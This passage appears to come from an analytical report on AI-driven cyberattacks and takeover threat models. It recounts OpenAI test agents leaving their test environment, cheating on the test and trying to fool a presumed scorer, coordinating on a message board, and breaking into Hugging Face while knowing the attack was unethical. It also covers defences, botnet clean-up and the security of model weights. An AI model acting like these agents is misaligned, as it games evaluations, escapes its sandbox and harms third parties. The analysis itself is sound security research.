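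The human results also show the value of variety. The ten testers found 49 different vulnerabilities, nearly four times as many as the best of them found alone. Most testers found the same two, but most of the other vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two people. Ten copies of one agent would probably overlap more in what they found. The better version of ARTEMIS used five different models as supervisors, which may have given it some of this variety, although Lin and colleagues attribute its lead to stronger models.

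This is only modest evidence about hardened targets. University staff watched the logs for problems but did not try to remove the testers. The scoring also rewarded any serious vulnerability anywhere on the network, whereas an attacker with a single target needs a route to one particular machine. The network was also far from impenetrable, since every professional found at least one flaw that gave administrator-level access to some part of it.

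### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and did have working defences. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off, and many of the agents looked for ways to cheat. They left their test environment and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face because they thought it held useful information about the test.

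Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and thought. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

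The attack moved quickly after a slow start. On the morning of July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a flaw that made a Hugging Face server reveal private files. Another agent reproduced the attack, and hundreds dropped other work to join. About 11 hours later, one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face worker, a program that processes users' datasets.

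According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of these production workers. They went from the first worker to administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face reported finding no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

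Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which "went nowhere" (Fortune, 2026). The failures did not stop the agents, because they needed only a few actions to work and could build on those.

#### How the company noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. It locked the agents out on July 13, about two days after the first command ran on a worker. That is much shorter than Mandiant's median of 14 days, but several times longer than the agents needed to gain administrative access. The intrusion took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

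The lockout is also weak evidence of how well the company could have resisted the full attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about the same moment early on July 12, probably because something outside the attack shut them down. After that, Hugging Face faced only the remaining agents.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on July 20.

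### What sharing changed

Lohn's calculations assume that attackers don't tell each other what they have learned. In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents working on separate runs of the test did. They posted logins, stolen keys, working attacks and failed ideas, and some agents took on particular parts of the intrusion while others coordinated.

An invented example shows how much sharing discoveries can matter. Suppose an intrusion has three difficult steps, and each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of solving any given step in the time available. If the agents work alone, each has a one-in-a-million chance of solving all three. If they share every discovery, a step is solved for everyone as soon as one agent solves it.

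| Chance per agent at each step | Effectively independent agents | Success without sharing | Success with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 0.07% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 70 | 0.007% | 13% |
| 0.01% | 700 | Under one in a billion | 0.03% |

Sharing therefore lets many short runs work like one long run, which is the best argument that many shallow attacks can replace a deep one. But the agents still need a reasonable chance of solving each step and enough variety in what they try. If they are a hundred times less likely to solve a step, sharing hardly helps.

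The events at Hugging Face look somewhat like the first row. The agent that found the exposed logins also found the first flaw, and a different agent was the first to run commands. OpenAI attributes the main attack chain to copies of a single internal model, so these two agents were probably no more skilled than hundreds of others. They happened to try the right thing, and the other agents could then build on their progress.

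Nobody has repeated the intrusion with one agent, so how much the number of agents contributed is unknown. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even over a long run, but their main examples concern attempts to cheat on the test rather than the break-in at Hugging Face.

#### Shared mistakes and shared losses

Sharing also spread errors among the agents. Early on, they worked out how to produce correct answers to the test without solving the tasks. They believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and disqualify them, so hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such scorer, and that the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. If a thousand agents had worked separately, a few might have tried submitting them.

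The group also lost access together when Hugging Face cancelled the stolen keys its agents relied on. An organisation that detects such a group can undo much of the agents' shared progress at once, provided it finds everything they have taken.

#### Almost no dissent

A large human team might contain someone who refuses to take part or warns the victim. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". The 90% figure doesn't show whether the remaining agents objected or were just doing something else.

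The agents were most clearly reluctant when their own interests were at stake. Some experiments would help the group but probably make the agent that ran them fail its test. One agent promised to run such an experiment, tried to put it off for two hours, and seems to have gone ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its word. Rival criminals would rarely make this sacrifice, but a group of copies can accept losing some of its members to learn about the target.

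The records behind these findings were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Exposed passwords, new flaws and a strong model

The intrusion combined breadth and depth. The agents began with logins that were exposed on the internet, where anyone searching widely enough could have found them. To get from there into the company's production systems, they needed previously unknown flaws and an understanding of how those systems fitted together. It is not clear that either the logins or the flaws would have been enough alone.

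The main attacker, OpenAI's internal model, was also capable. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to persist with difficult tasks and to work with other agents. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the activity to this model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy.

One GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced an attack that another agent had worked out, and ran code on a worker, but the system blocked its attempts to go further. A second used a key from the message board to read ten rows of protected data. Weaker agents can evidently use stronger ones' discoveries, so a few capable agents could make many ordinary ones more dangerous. This does not show that the ordinary agents could have succeeded without that help.

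OpenAI describes Hugging Face's systems as "hardened production environments". Hugging Face had monitoring and staff who responded, but it must process files uploaded by strangers, which gives outsiders a route to its internal machines that a bank or an army would normally avoid. The SANS Internet Storm Center considered the techniques ordinary and only the autonomy new. It also advised treating OpenAI's account as marketing until it was corroborated. Hugging Face's own records and the METR and Redwood investigation have since corroborated the main events, although the extent of the damage was outside the investigation's scope.

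The agents were looking for clues about the test's scorer. Even with administrative access, they found little of use before most of them stopped, because Hugging Face did not have what they needed. One of the leading agents had been pursuing a possible connection between Hugging Face's machines and the test itself, and it dropped the idea when others found none.

### End-to-end attacks since February 2026

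In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, said that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack. The closest case was GTG-1002, in which people still approved the important steps. The report's statement no longer holds, because five months later OpenAI's models chose a victim, broke in, moved between its systems and took data. People had launched the agents and given them a hacking test, but nobody directed any part of the attack.

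The Hugging Face case was the most serious of several. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Software makers were issuing patches at a record rate, but as of September nobody had seen a matching rise in attacks.

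Attacks did rise in the autumn, but with less capable tools. Attackers were combining hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Criminals could therefore launch many attacks, but most of the models that had shown they could carry out deep intrusions were in laboratories or behind safeguards. OpenAI never released the internal model that led the attack on Hugging Face, but it has released GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved Zero Energy every time. How long criminals go without such capable models depends on whether they can get around Astra's safeguards and how soon they can download an equally capable model that has none.

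## How defenders respond to attacks at scale

When a thousand AI agents attack at once, defenders have a thousand chances to notice them. Herley pointed out that mass attacks by human criminals alert every defender at once. Attacking many targets might therefore be self-defeating, because a method stops working sooner when an attacker uses it more widely.

How far one detection protects other potential victims depends on how defenders can use it. A security company that finds a malicious file can write a signature, a pattern that identifies the file, and send it to all its customers. An attacker can get around a signature by rewriting the file, as AI agents did for the Russian operation GTG-20006. A patch fixes the vulnerability however the attacker writes the exploit, but it protects only the owners who install it. A password reset shuts out every agent using that password, but usually at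 only one organisation. Defenders can act fastest when all the infected machines depend on one server or web address, because whoever takes control of it can affect every machine at once without the owners' help.

### The web address that stopped WannaCry

Before encrypting anything, each new copy of WannaCry tried to contact a certain web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. Nobody owned the address until Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, registered it on May 12, 2017, the day of the outbreak. He was tracking the worm and didn't yet know what the address did, according to his post *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017).

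In May 2017, a researcher at Kryptos Logic registered a web address that stopped the WannaCry worm from encrypting files on machines that could reach it. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), published two weeks later, estimates that the worm had disrupted a few hundred thousand systems by then. Over those two weeks, the address prevented encryption in another 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections, on perhaps 2 to 3 million machines.

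This success depended partly on luck, because the worm's makers could easily have left out the check. It was also fragile. Other attackers flooded the address with traffic, and if they had knocked it offline, the worm would have started encrypting files again.

Registering the address didn't fix the flaw that let the worm in. The firm's end-of-year retrospective, also titled *WannaCry* (2017), counted at least 100 million contacts with the address every month, and the number was rising. One machine can make many contacts, so this is not a count of infected machines. One cause was companies setting up new computers from old copies of Windows that lacked the patch. At least 250 companies worth over $1 billion had each made more than 1,000 contacts. Mackenzie wrote in *WannaCry Aftershock* that the worm still affected thousands of computers more than two years after the outbreak.

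### Removing backdoors from other people's servers

After the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange servers, defenders had to remove the web shells that intruders had left behind. Microsoft published patches on March 2, and the FBI and CISA issued joint advice on March 10. Owners cleaned thousands of machines, but hundreds of web shells remained at the end of the month. On April 13, six weeks after the patches, the FBI deleted one early hacking group's remaining web shells from US servers with a court's permission. It sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete the shell.

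The Justice Department (2021) says that each of these web shells had its own file name and location, which may have made them harder for owners to find. Even this simple variation apparently made the usual advice on what to look for less useful. The FBI removed the web shells from as many systems as it could, but it didn't patch the servers or look for other malware, so an intruder who had already moved further into a network could have stayed there. Nobody seems to have published a count of the servers that remained compromised in other ways.

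### Botnets that outlived their operators

The makers of the Conficker worm had prepared for defenders to seize their web addresses. Each infected machine used a formula to generate 250 new addresses a day and tried them all, and the makers needed to register only one to send new orders. Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage web addresses formed a working group to block all 250 every day. A new version of the worm then raised the number to 50,000. According to the Conficker Working Group's *Lessons Learned* (2010), the group had less than three weeks to organise the blocking with over 100 countries. It largely succeeded in keeping the makers from controlling the infected machines.

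Cleaning the machines infected by Conficker went much worse. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million still infected six years later. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, about two years after Microsoft's patch, and then fell by 37% a year in the median country. Countries with national centres for helping people clean their computers did no better than others. Other attackers also infected some of these machines. About 15% of the internet addresses linked to a newer botnet, GameoverZeus, also appeared in records of Conficker infections, though the overlap was only 6% in a day-by-day comparison.

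In March 2026, authorities in the US, Canada and Germany seized servers and web addresses used by the operators of four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together, the botnets had compromised more than three million devices, such as routers and cameras, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* reports that Aisuru's daily attack volume fell by about 66%, but its operators carried on with fewer servers and new ways of infecting devices. There seems to be no published figure for how many devices stayed infected. Seizing a server doesn't remove malware from the devices that contact it, so the number was probably large at first.

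These operators had adapted to earlier setbacks. Unit 42 found a version of Kimwolf that its developers had changed because of server takedowns in December 2025. In January, a security firm published the weakness that Kimwolf used to spread. The disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but operators of other botnets copied the method and competed for the same devices.

Some botnets have no central server to seize. In Sality, which had existed since at least 2003, infected computers passed instructions directly to one another. Defenders took until the end of August 2026 to cut more than 15,000 of these computers off from the operators (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). The longer job of finding and cleaning the computers was only beginning, according to CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades*.

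### Why an attacker's holdings level off

Suppose an attacker gains 1,000 new footholds a day and loses 5% of its footholds each day to clean-up. The total grows until it reaches 20,000, when the daily loss is also 1,000. In general, the total levels off at the number gained each day divided by the share lost each day.

| New footholds a day | Share lost each day | Holdings level off at |
|---|---|---|
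| 1,000 | 5% | 20,000 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 5,000 |
| 500 | 20% | 2,500 |

An attacker with twice as many agents might double its footholds, but defenders can cancel that gain by doubling the share they remove each day. The last two rows show a coordinated response. A shared signature raises the daily loss from 5% to 20%, and then patches halve the number of new footholds. Together they reduce the total from 20,000 to 2,500.

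A single large clean-up does much less. If defenders removed 90% of the 20,000 footholds in one day and changed nothing else, the attacker would be back to about 16,000 a month later. To have a lasting effect, defenders have to make new break-ins harder or consistently find intruders faster.

A 5% daily loss is a reasonable guess for organisations that investigate intrusions. It removes half of any group of footholds in about two weeks, which fits Mandiant's median of 14 days before discovery if discovery always leads to removal. The loss can be much lower elsewhere, as with Conficker, whose decline works out at about 0.13% a day. At that rate, 1,000 new infections a day would eventually sustain about 780,000 infected machines, though reaching half that number would take around a year and a half. Owners probably cleaned more than 0.13% of machines a day, because new infections offset some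 of the removals.

In late 2023, somebody sent out an update meant to shut down the Mozi botnet, which infects routers, video recorders and similar devices. The update seems to have had little lasting effect. About two years later, *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found an average of 12,500 infected devices a day, and the number was fairly stable. Earlier studies had found 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022.

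Half of the Mozi botnet's infections lasted less than 10.4 hours, and the average was 48.8 hours. To stay the same size, the botnet needed between 4,000 and 6,000 new infections a day, depending on how many of the 12,500 devices were infected at once. At that rate of loss, an attacker who gained 1,000 footholds a day would hold only about 2,000 at a time.

Patching reduces the supply of new victims, but people keep connecting old equipment. Mozi exploits no flaw newer than 2022, yet its infections in Pakistan rose sharply in September 2025, going from 4 infected addresses to 1,014 at one internet provider. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that old devices had been added to the network.

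Levelling off matters most to an attacker that needs lasting control, such as one running copies of an AI on stolen chips. An attacker that wants disruption may need the machines only briefly. If it gained 100,000 footholds in one day and lost 5% of them each day, it would still have about 77,000 five days later. Being easy to detect may even help such an attacker, because defenders sometimes cause disruption themselves, as Japanese banks and airlines did in response to PHP2Shell.

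### Owners who patch late or never

Microsoft patched the flaw WannaCry used 59 days before the attack. An owner who took 43 days to fix the flaw completely, Verizon's latest figure, would have been safe about two weeks before WannaCry appeared. Mandiant estimates that exploitation now begins, on average, a week before the patch, which removes that margin for the flaws attackers care about most.

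Many organisations don't plan to patch quickly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained any staff in security during the past year. The paper argues that neglecting security has often been a sensible gamble because criminals didn't have time to attack every vulnerable company. Cheap AI attacks would make neglect much riskier.

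AI also helps defenders, but the paper predicts that these trailing-edge organisations will benefit least. A large technology company can have agents search its software for flaws and release fixes within days, while a company with old software and hardly any security staff may not install the fixes it already gets. The paper draws on earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that extra investment tends to favour the attacker when both sides invest little and the defender when both invest a lot, because the defender can eventually find nearly all the flaws in a system that doesn't change.

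The objection that broad attacks set off too many warnings is therefore strongest for organisations that respond to them. At other organisations, an attacker can set off many warnings without losing much. These organisations are often poor places from which to reach a hardened target, but the WannaCry records show that large companies also have neglected machines.

### The dispute over "machine speed"

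In October 2025 the security writer Bruce Schneier, with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, warned that AI attacks could happen faster than people can respond. Their essay on Schneier on Security, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, says that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch a flaw after it becomes known. It also suggests that AI could help defenders in stages, first by helping researchers find flaws faster. Software makers might then repair flaws automatically before release, and organisations might eventually patch other companies' products themselves. The essay describes all of this as speculation.

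Hutchins's *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, September 2026) argues that attacks have been automated for decades and that ordinary defences stop fast attacks as well as slow ones. Language models are slow compared with the SQL Slammer worm, which in 2003 doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes.

Hutchins also uses figures from the security firm CrowdStrike, which measures how long criminals take, after first getting in, to reach another machine or gain higher privileges. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. He points out that the average was already falling before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. CrowdStrike's graph starts only in 2021, so this is weak evidence of an older trend. But no one, including CrowdStrike, seems to have shown that AI caused the later fall.

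Whatever the cause, the 29-minute figure supports part of Schneier's warning. Hutchins says an organisation can take days to get from an alert to a completed clean-up, because staff have to check the alert, declare an incident and agree on what to do. An AI that reads alerts instantly would save little of that time. Human attackers already move faster than this process, so faster AI attackers would change less than the phrase "machine speed" suggests.

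Speed matters more against organisations that respond within hours. At Hugging Face, the agents had administrative access in under 13 hours, while the company took about two days to lock them out. For cases like this, Hutchins recommends having security software disconnect a machine and lock its accounts as soon as it detects password theft. Most such software can already do this. He also recommends storing passwords where an intruder can't read them, giving every computer a different administrator password, and blocking connections between machines that don't need to communicate.

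The AI-run attacks of 2026 mostly support this advice. The FortiGate attacker failed against patched services and closed ports, and the FBI saw security software stop ARTEX agents from reaching domain controllers. But Cairn's agents found a new flaw, so patching wouldn't have kept them out. Hutchins argues that even in such cases, an intruder has to do detectable things after getting in.

His claims about what AI attackers can do are out of date. He relied on Mythos Preview's April results on an undefended network, estimated that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000, and concluded that criminals could hire people for less. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was reliably getting through a harder undefended network, in one case for about $50, so cost is no longer a good reason to expect criminals to prefer hiring people.

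Hutchins also called AI-automated attacks "extremely rare" and promised to raise the alarm if major ones began. Vapor Panda's ARTEX intrusions and the rise in attacks that Britain's cyber agency reported followed within two months. Nobody has published a reliable count of AI-run attacks, so they may still be a small share of the total.

Schneier and his co-authors overstated how often defenders no longer have time to patch. Attackers never use most new flaws and can take days to make one work, as with PHP2Shell. Blocking unnecessary connections and limiting what each account can do protect system owners even when they patch the wrong flaw first.

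## Targets that require knowledge of one particular system

Clean-up limits how many machines an attacker can control at once, but for some goals the number hardly matters. An attacker who wants to sabotage a particular uranium plant or run a particular region's power grid has to get into that system and understand it.

Companies with heavy machinery usually have two networks. Staff use the office network for email and billing, while a control network connects the industrial computers, called controllers, that open valves and start motors. Well-run companies restrict traffic between the two, so an intruder who gets into the office network may still be unable to reach the controllers.

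An intruder who reaches the control network can often break things without understanding them, for instance by erasing a controller's software. Controlling the machinery is harder, because the attacker has to know how it will respond to each command and keep the operators from noticing or taking over. Breaking infrastructure can serve a goal to which many attacks contribute, such as widespread disruption, but using infrastructure to rule would require controlling particular systems, perhaps for months.

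### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most researchers believe the US and Israel built it, though neither has admitted it. Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, spent three years analysing the code and concluded that it was aimed at "one specific, unique target".

Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* describes two attacks within Stuxnet. One raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, and the other changed their rotor speed. During the pressure attack, Stuxnet replayed earlier sensor readings so the operators' screens looked normal. An extract in Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) calls the pressure attack about ten times as complex and stealthy as the rotor attack. The pressure attack also came first, and researchers discovered the rotor attack comparatively quickly.

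The worm's makers had to know how the plant's equipment fitted together and what would make these particular centrifuges fail. They reportedly tested the worm on centrifuges of the same type. Forensic evidence suggests that development took five years (Maschmeyer, *The Subversive Trilemma*, 2021).

Spreading widely helped the Stuxnet worm reach its target. The control network at Natanz had no internet connection, so the worm had to get in on USB sticks and contractors' computers. The security firm Symantec estimated that it infected about 100,000 computers, but its attack ran only where it detected the equipment it was designed to sabotage. The wide spread also led to its discovery in June 2010, when an antivirus company in Belarus found it on computers that had nothing to do with Natanz.

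Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*. That was roughly a tenth of those installed, and Iran kept enriching uranium. An analysis summarised by Harvard's Belfer Center found that the operation probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and was relatively ineffective.

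In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, Lindsay (2013) argued from this case that turning a break-in into a working weapon is so complex that it slightly favours stronger countries and makes defence more feasible than people think. Many people had expected hacking to let weak countries threaten strong ones cheaply. One operation is limited evidence for Lindsay's general conclusion. Stuxnet's makers also wanted to stay hidden and avoid damage elsewhere, and an attacker who cared about neither could have worked faster.

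### Two blackouts in Ukraine

In May 2014, Sandworm, the Russian military hacking group that later made NotPetya, began sending phishing emails to Ukrainian energy companies. Five months later it was exploiting a flaw in the software that operators use to control equipment. It needed another 14 months to learn how to use the system, according to Maschmeyer.

On December 23, 2015, the hackers used the companies' own controls to disconnect about 30 substations by hand, and 230,000 people lost power. They flooded the companies' phone lines and later wiped computers to slow the repairs. Staff restored the power within six hours by switching to manual control. All the companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier, but none had acted, so the hackers were lucky to get that far.

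A year later, Sandworm cut the power to part of Kyiv with malware that sent the commands automatically. The malware could in theory have disabled protective equipment and caused lasting damage. But the hackers overlooked that the control system reversed the order of network addresses, so some of their commands never reached their targets. The grid operator restored power in 75 minutes, again by hand.

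Maschmeyer gives the preparation time as 19 months for the first attack and 31 for the second. The 31 months include the first 19, so the second attack took only a year of further work. Despite the extra preparation, the second blackout was shorter, partly because the defenders had learned from the first.

### Volt Typhoon's years inside US infrastructure

In February 2024, CISA, the FBI and other agencies reported that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had been inside the networks of some US infrastructure operators for at least five years. Its victims included communications, energy, transport and water companies. The group mostly used stolen logins and tools that come with Windows, which gave security software little to detect.

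The hacking group Volt Typhoon spent nine months moving through one water utility's network and reached a server next to the control equipment. It stayed for more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Dragos, an industrial security firm, found that the group had taken information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid there.

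The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis. It is not known to have done so, so there is no physical effect to measure. Its record shows that skilled intruders can keep hidden access for years, but not how much they could do with it.

Volt Typhoon got in by more ordinary means, often by exploiting flaws in internet-facing devices such as firewalls. It hid its traffic behind hundreds of hacked office routers that their makers no longer updated. An attacker with many shallow footholds could do both. Staying for years without setting off an alarm was harder.

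### Speed, effect and control

Maschmeyer argues that this kind of work involves a three-way trade-off between speed, control over the system and what happens to it, and intensity, which is how severe the effects are and how many targets they reach. Hackers need time to learn how a system works, and if they hurry they make mistakes. If they go after more systems, they are more likely to be discovered or to cause unintended damage.

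Three other Russian operations against Ukraine illustrate the trade-off:

- In 2014, hackers had about two months to prepare an attack on the election commission's computers. They overlooked its backups, and the commission restored its systems before the vote.
- NotPetya took six months and disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine, but its makers lost control of where it spread.
- BadRabbit, a more controlled successor, took a year and affected only about 200 targets.

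Of the five operations, including the two blackouts, only NotPetya had a measurable effect on the balance of power. It reduced Ukraine's economic output in 2017 by about 0.5%. The broadest and least controlled attack therefore did the most harm, but Ukraine did not abandon the move towards the European Union that Russia wanted to stop.

Five operations by one country against another can't establish a general law, and any failure is easy to explain afterwards as a lack of control. But the trade-off is a useful warning against adding up the best features of different attacks, such as NotPetya's reach and Stuxnet's precision. In a later reply to a critic, Maschmeyer (2022) added that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. That tendency would apply to a takeover, which would be both.

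The trade-off applies to an attacker of a given skill, so a more skilled attacker could do better on all three counts. Some of the delay may also come from the attackers' own organisations. According to an article on War on the Rocks, US military cyber operations take weeks or months because the force inherited the patient culture of intelligence work, not because the technology requires it. AI agents would not have this culture, but they would still have to learn the target's system.

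### What it takes to protect model weights

Stealing the weights of a leading AI model is another goal with a single target. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels for weights, based on the attackers each level should withstand.

| Level | Should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack everyone indiscriminately |
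| SL2 | Most professional attacks that are opportunistic or take moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can each run over 100 a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

For SL5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such attacks, and in 2024 it considered this level impossible to achieve. The experts disagreed widely about the top two levels, with some thinking SL3 measures would stop every attacker and others thinking nothing would stop the most capable states. A first version of a detailed standard for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026.

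On this scale, indiscriminate attacks are the easiest to stop. But the scale rates the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND notes that the overall risk is higher with many attempts. The scale also assumes that each class of attacker has all the abilities of the classes below it. Thousands of copies of a mediocre AI don't fit this order well, because they might have as much manpower as a state but only an amateur's judgement. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable.

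The higher levels do defend against large numbers of attempts, by requiring two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose each layer stops 90% of attempts and, as in Lohn's calculations, the layers fail independently. Out of a million attempts, 10,000 would get through two layers and 100 would get through four, and there would be a 1% chance of any getting through eight.

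SL4 also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave. If the limit were one megabyte a second (an invented figure), copying five terabytes of weights would take 58 days. Sending more agents would not speed this up, because they would all share the same connection.

Other secrets are harder to confine. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) considers methods for improving AI systems. These methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a thief might learn one from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Extra attempts help an attacker much more with these secrets, since a valuable idea may be in hundreds of places, some of them poorly protected.

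### Important systems with weak entrances

Attackers have also disrupted important systems with very little skill. In spring 2021, criminals using DarkSide's ransomware got into Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. They logged in through an old remote-access account that required only a password, and that password had appeared in a leak. Eight days later they demanded a ransom, and the company paid about $4.4 million.

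Colonial shut the pipeline down itself to keep the ransomware from spreading to the control network. It restarted the pipeline five days later, after drivers had emptied many filling stations. There is no public evidence that the criminals reached the control network, but they could cause the shutdown without doing so because the company could not be sure that they hadn't.

Colonial was one of roughly 100 known DarkSide victims. A gang that attacks enough companies will sometimes hit one that a whole region depends on, but it can't count on hitting a particular one. DarkSide also had no control over the fuel, and the shutdown brought far more police attention than the gang wanted.

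In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards broke directly into industrial controllers. They looked for a model made by the Israeli company Unitronics, targeting units that owners had connected to the internet with the default password. US agencies counted at least 75 compromised controllers, 34 of them in American water systems. In Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the hackers put an anti-Israeli message on a controller's screen at a pumping station. Workers switched to manual operation, and the water supply continued. In western Ireland, an attack left about 180 homes without water for two days.

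These attacks skipped the office network, which weakens the claim that control systems always lie behind several defences. But the hackers broke or defaced whatever they found and showed no sign of knowing what each controller did. Getting into more controllers would have caused more small outages but would not have given anyone control of a large city's water.

### Poland's wind farms and heating plants

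The attacks on Poland's energy sector on December 29, 2025 were a much more serious test, because they combined shallow entry with experienced attackers. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by Poland's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Governments formally attributed the attacks to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

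Every affected wind and solar farm had a FortiGate firewall that accepted logins from the internet without multi-factor authentication. Energy companies often reuse passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have given access to many of them. Many of the controllers and other devices behind the firewalls still had default passwords. The attackers erased files or installed corrupted software, apparently automating some of the work. Where the computers that display a site's status had different passwords, the attackers failed to guess them and left those computers undamaged.

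#### Why the power stayed on

The attackers broke the equipment that lets grid operators monitor and control the farms remotely, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating. CERT Polska says the attackers' access also put generation at risk of interruption. It calculates that the national grid would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped generating.

ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026) puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, or 5% of national output. The continental European grid keeps reserves for a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts. An attacker who stopped two and a half times as much capacity at once could use up those reserves, though this would not necessarily cause a blackout. More attempts could therefore matter a great deal here. A country that gets its electricity from thousands of small, similarly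 configured sites has fewer single targets whose loss would be disastrous, but together those sites are closer to a pooled target.

The attackers had much deeper access at the large heating plant. Intruders had been active there since March, had taken control of the company's accounts, and had looked for industrial systems. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people were responsible throughout. On December 29, the attackers started a program to destroy data on more than 100 machines. Security software detected it altering decoy files and stopped it, then stopped a modified version the same day. These findings suggest that the attacks were some way from causing a blackout, although a minister said they had come "very close" to it.

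#### A second heating plant

A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, came closer to real harm. Its staff first blamed a contractor for the shutdown. After more than three months of investigation, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traced the attack to one of the wind farms.

The attackers went from the wind farm's firewall to a router connected to the grid operator's private mobile network, where any device could contact any other. They scanned the network, found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password, and used it to reach the plant's control network. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) says that nobody had previously seen a real attack use this route, and that the same insecure setting was common in Poland.

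After 11 days in the network, the attackers stopped the controllers for a steam turbine and the water treatment system, then locked them with new passwords. Staff started repairs while the attackers were still in the network, resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. Customers did not lose heat or electricity. The attackers also failed to reach some motor controls because they tried the wrong port, a mistake CERT Polska attributes to incomplete reconnaissance.

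This is good evidence that broad scanning can lead attackers to a control network its owner thought was isolated. But the scan led them to whichever plant had left a default password in place. They could stop the turbine, and there is no sign that they could have operated it.

### Attempts, knowledge or time

The last column of the table is a judgement about what would have helped the attackers most.

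| Case | Preparation or time inside | Physical effect | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | About five years | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges destroyed | More time undiscovered |
| Ukraine, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power for up to six hours | A way to prevent manual control |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Another 12 months | Part of Kyiv without power for 75 minutes | Knowledge of the control system |
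| Volt Typhoon | At least five years in some networks | None known | Unknown, as it did not attack |
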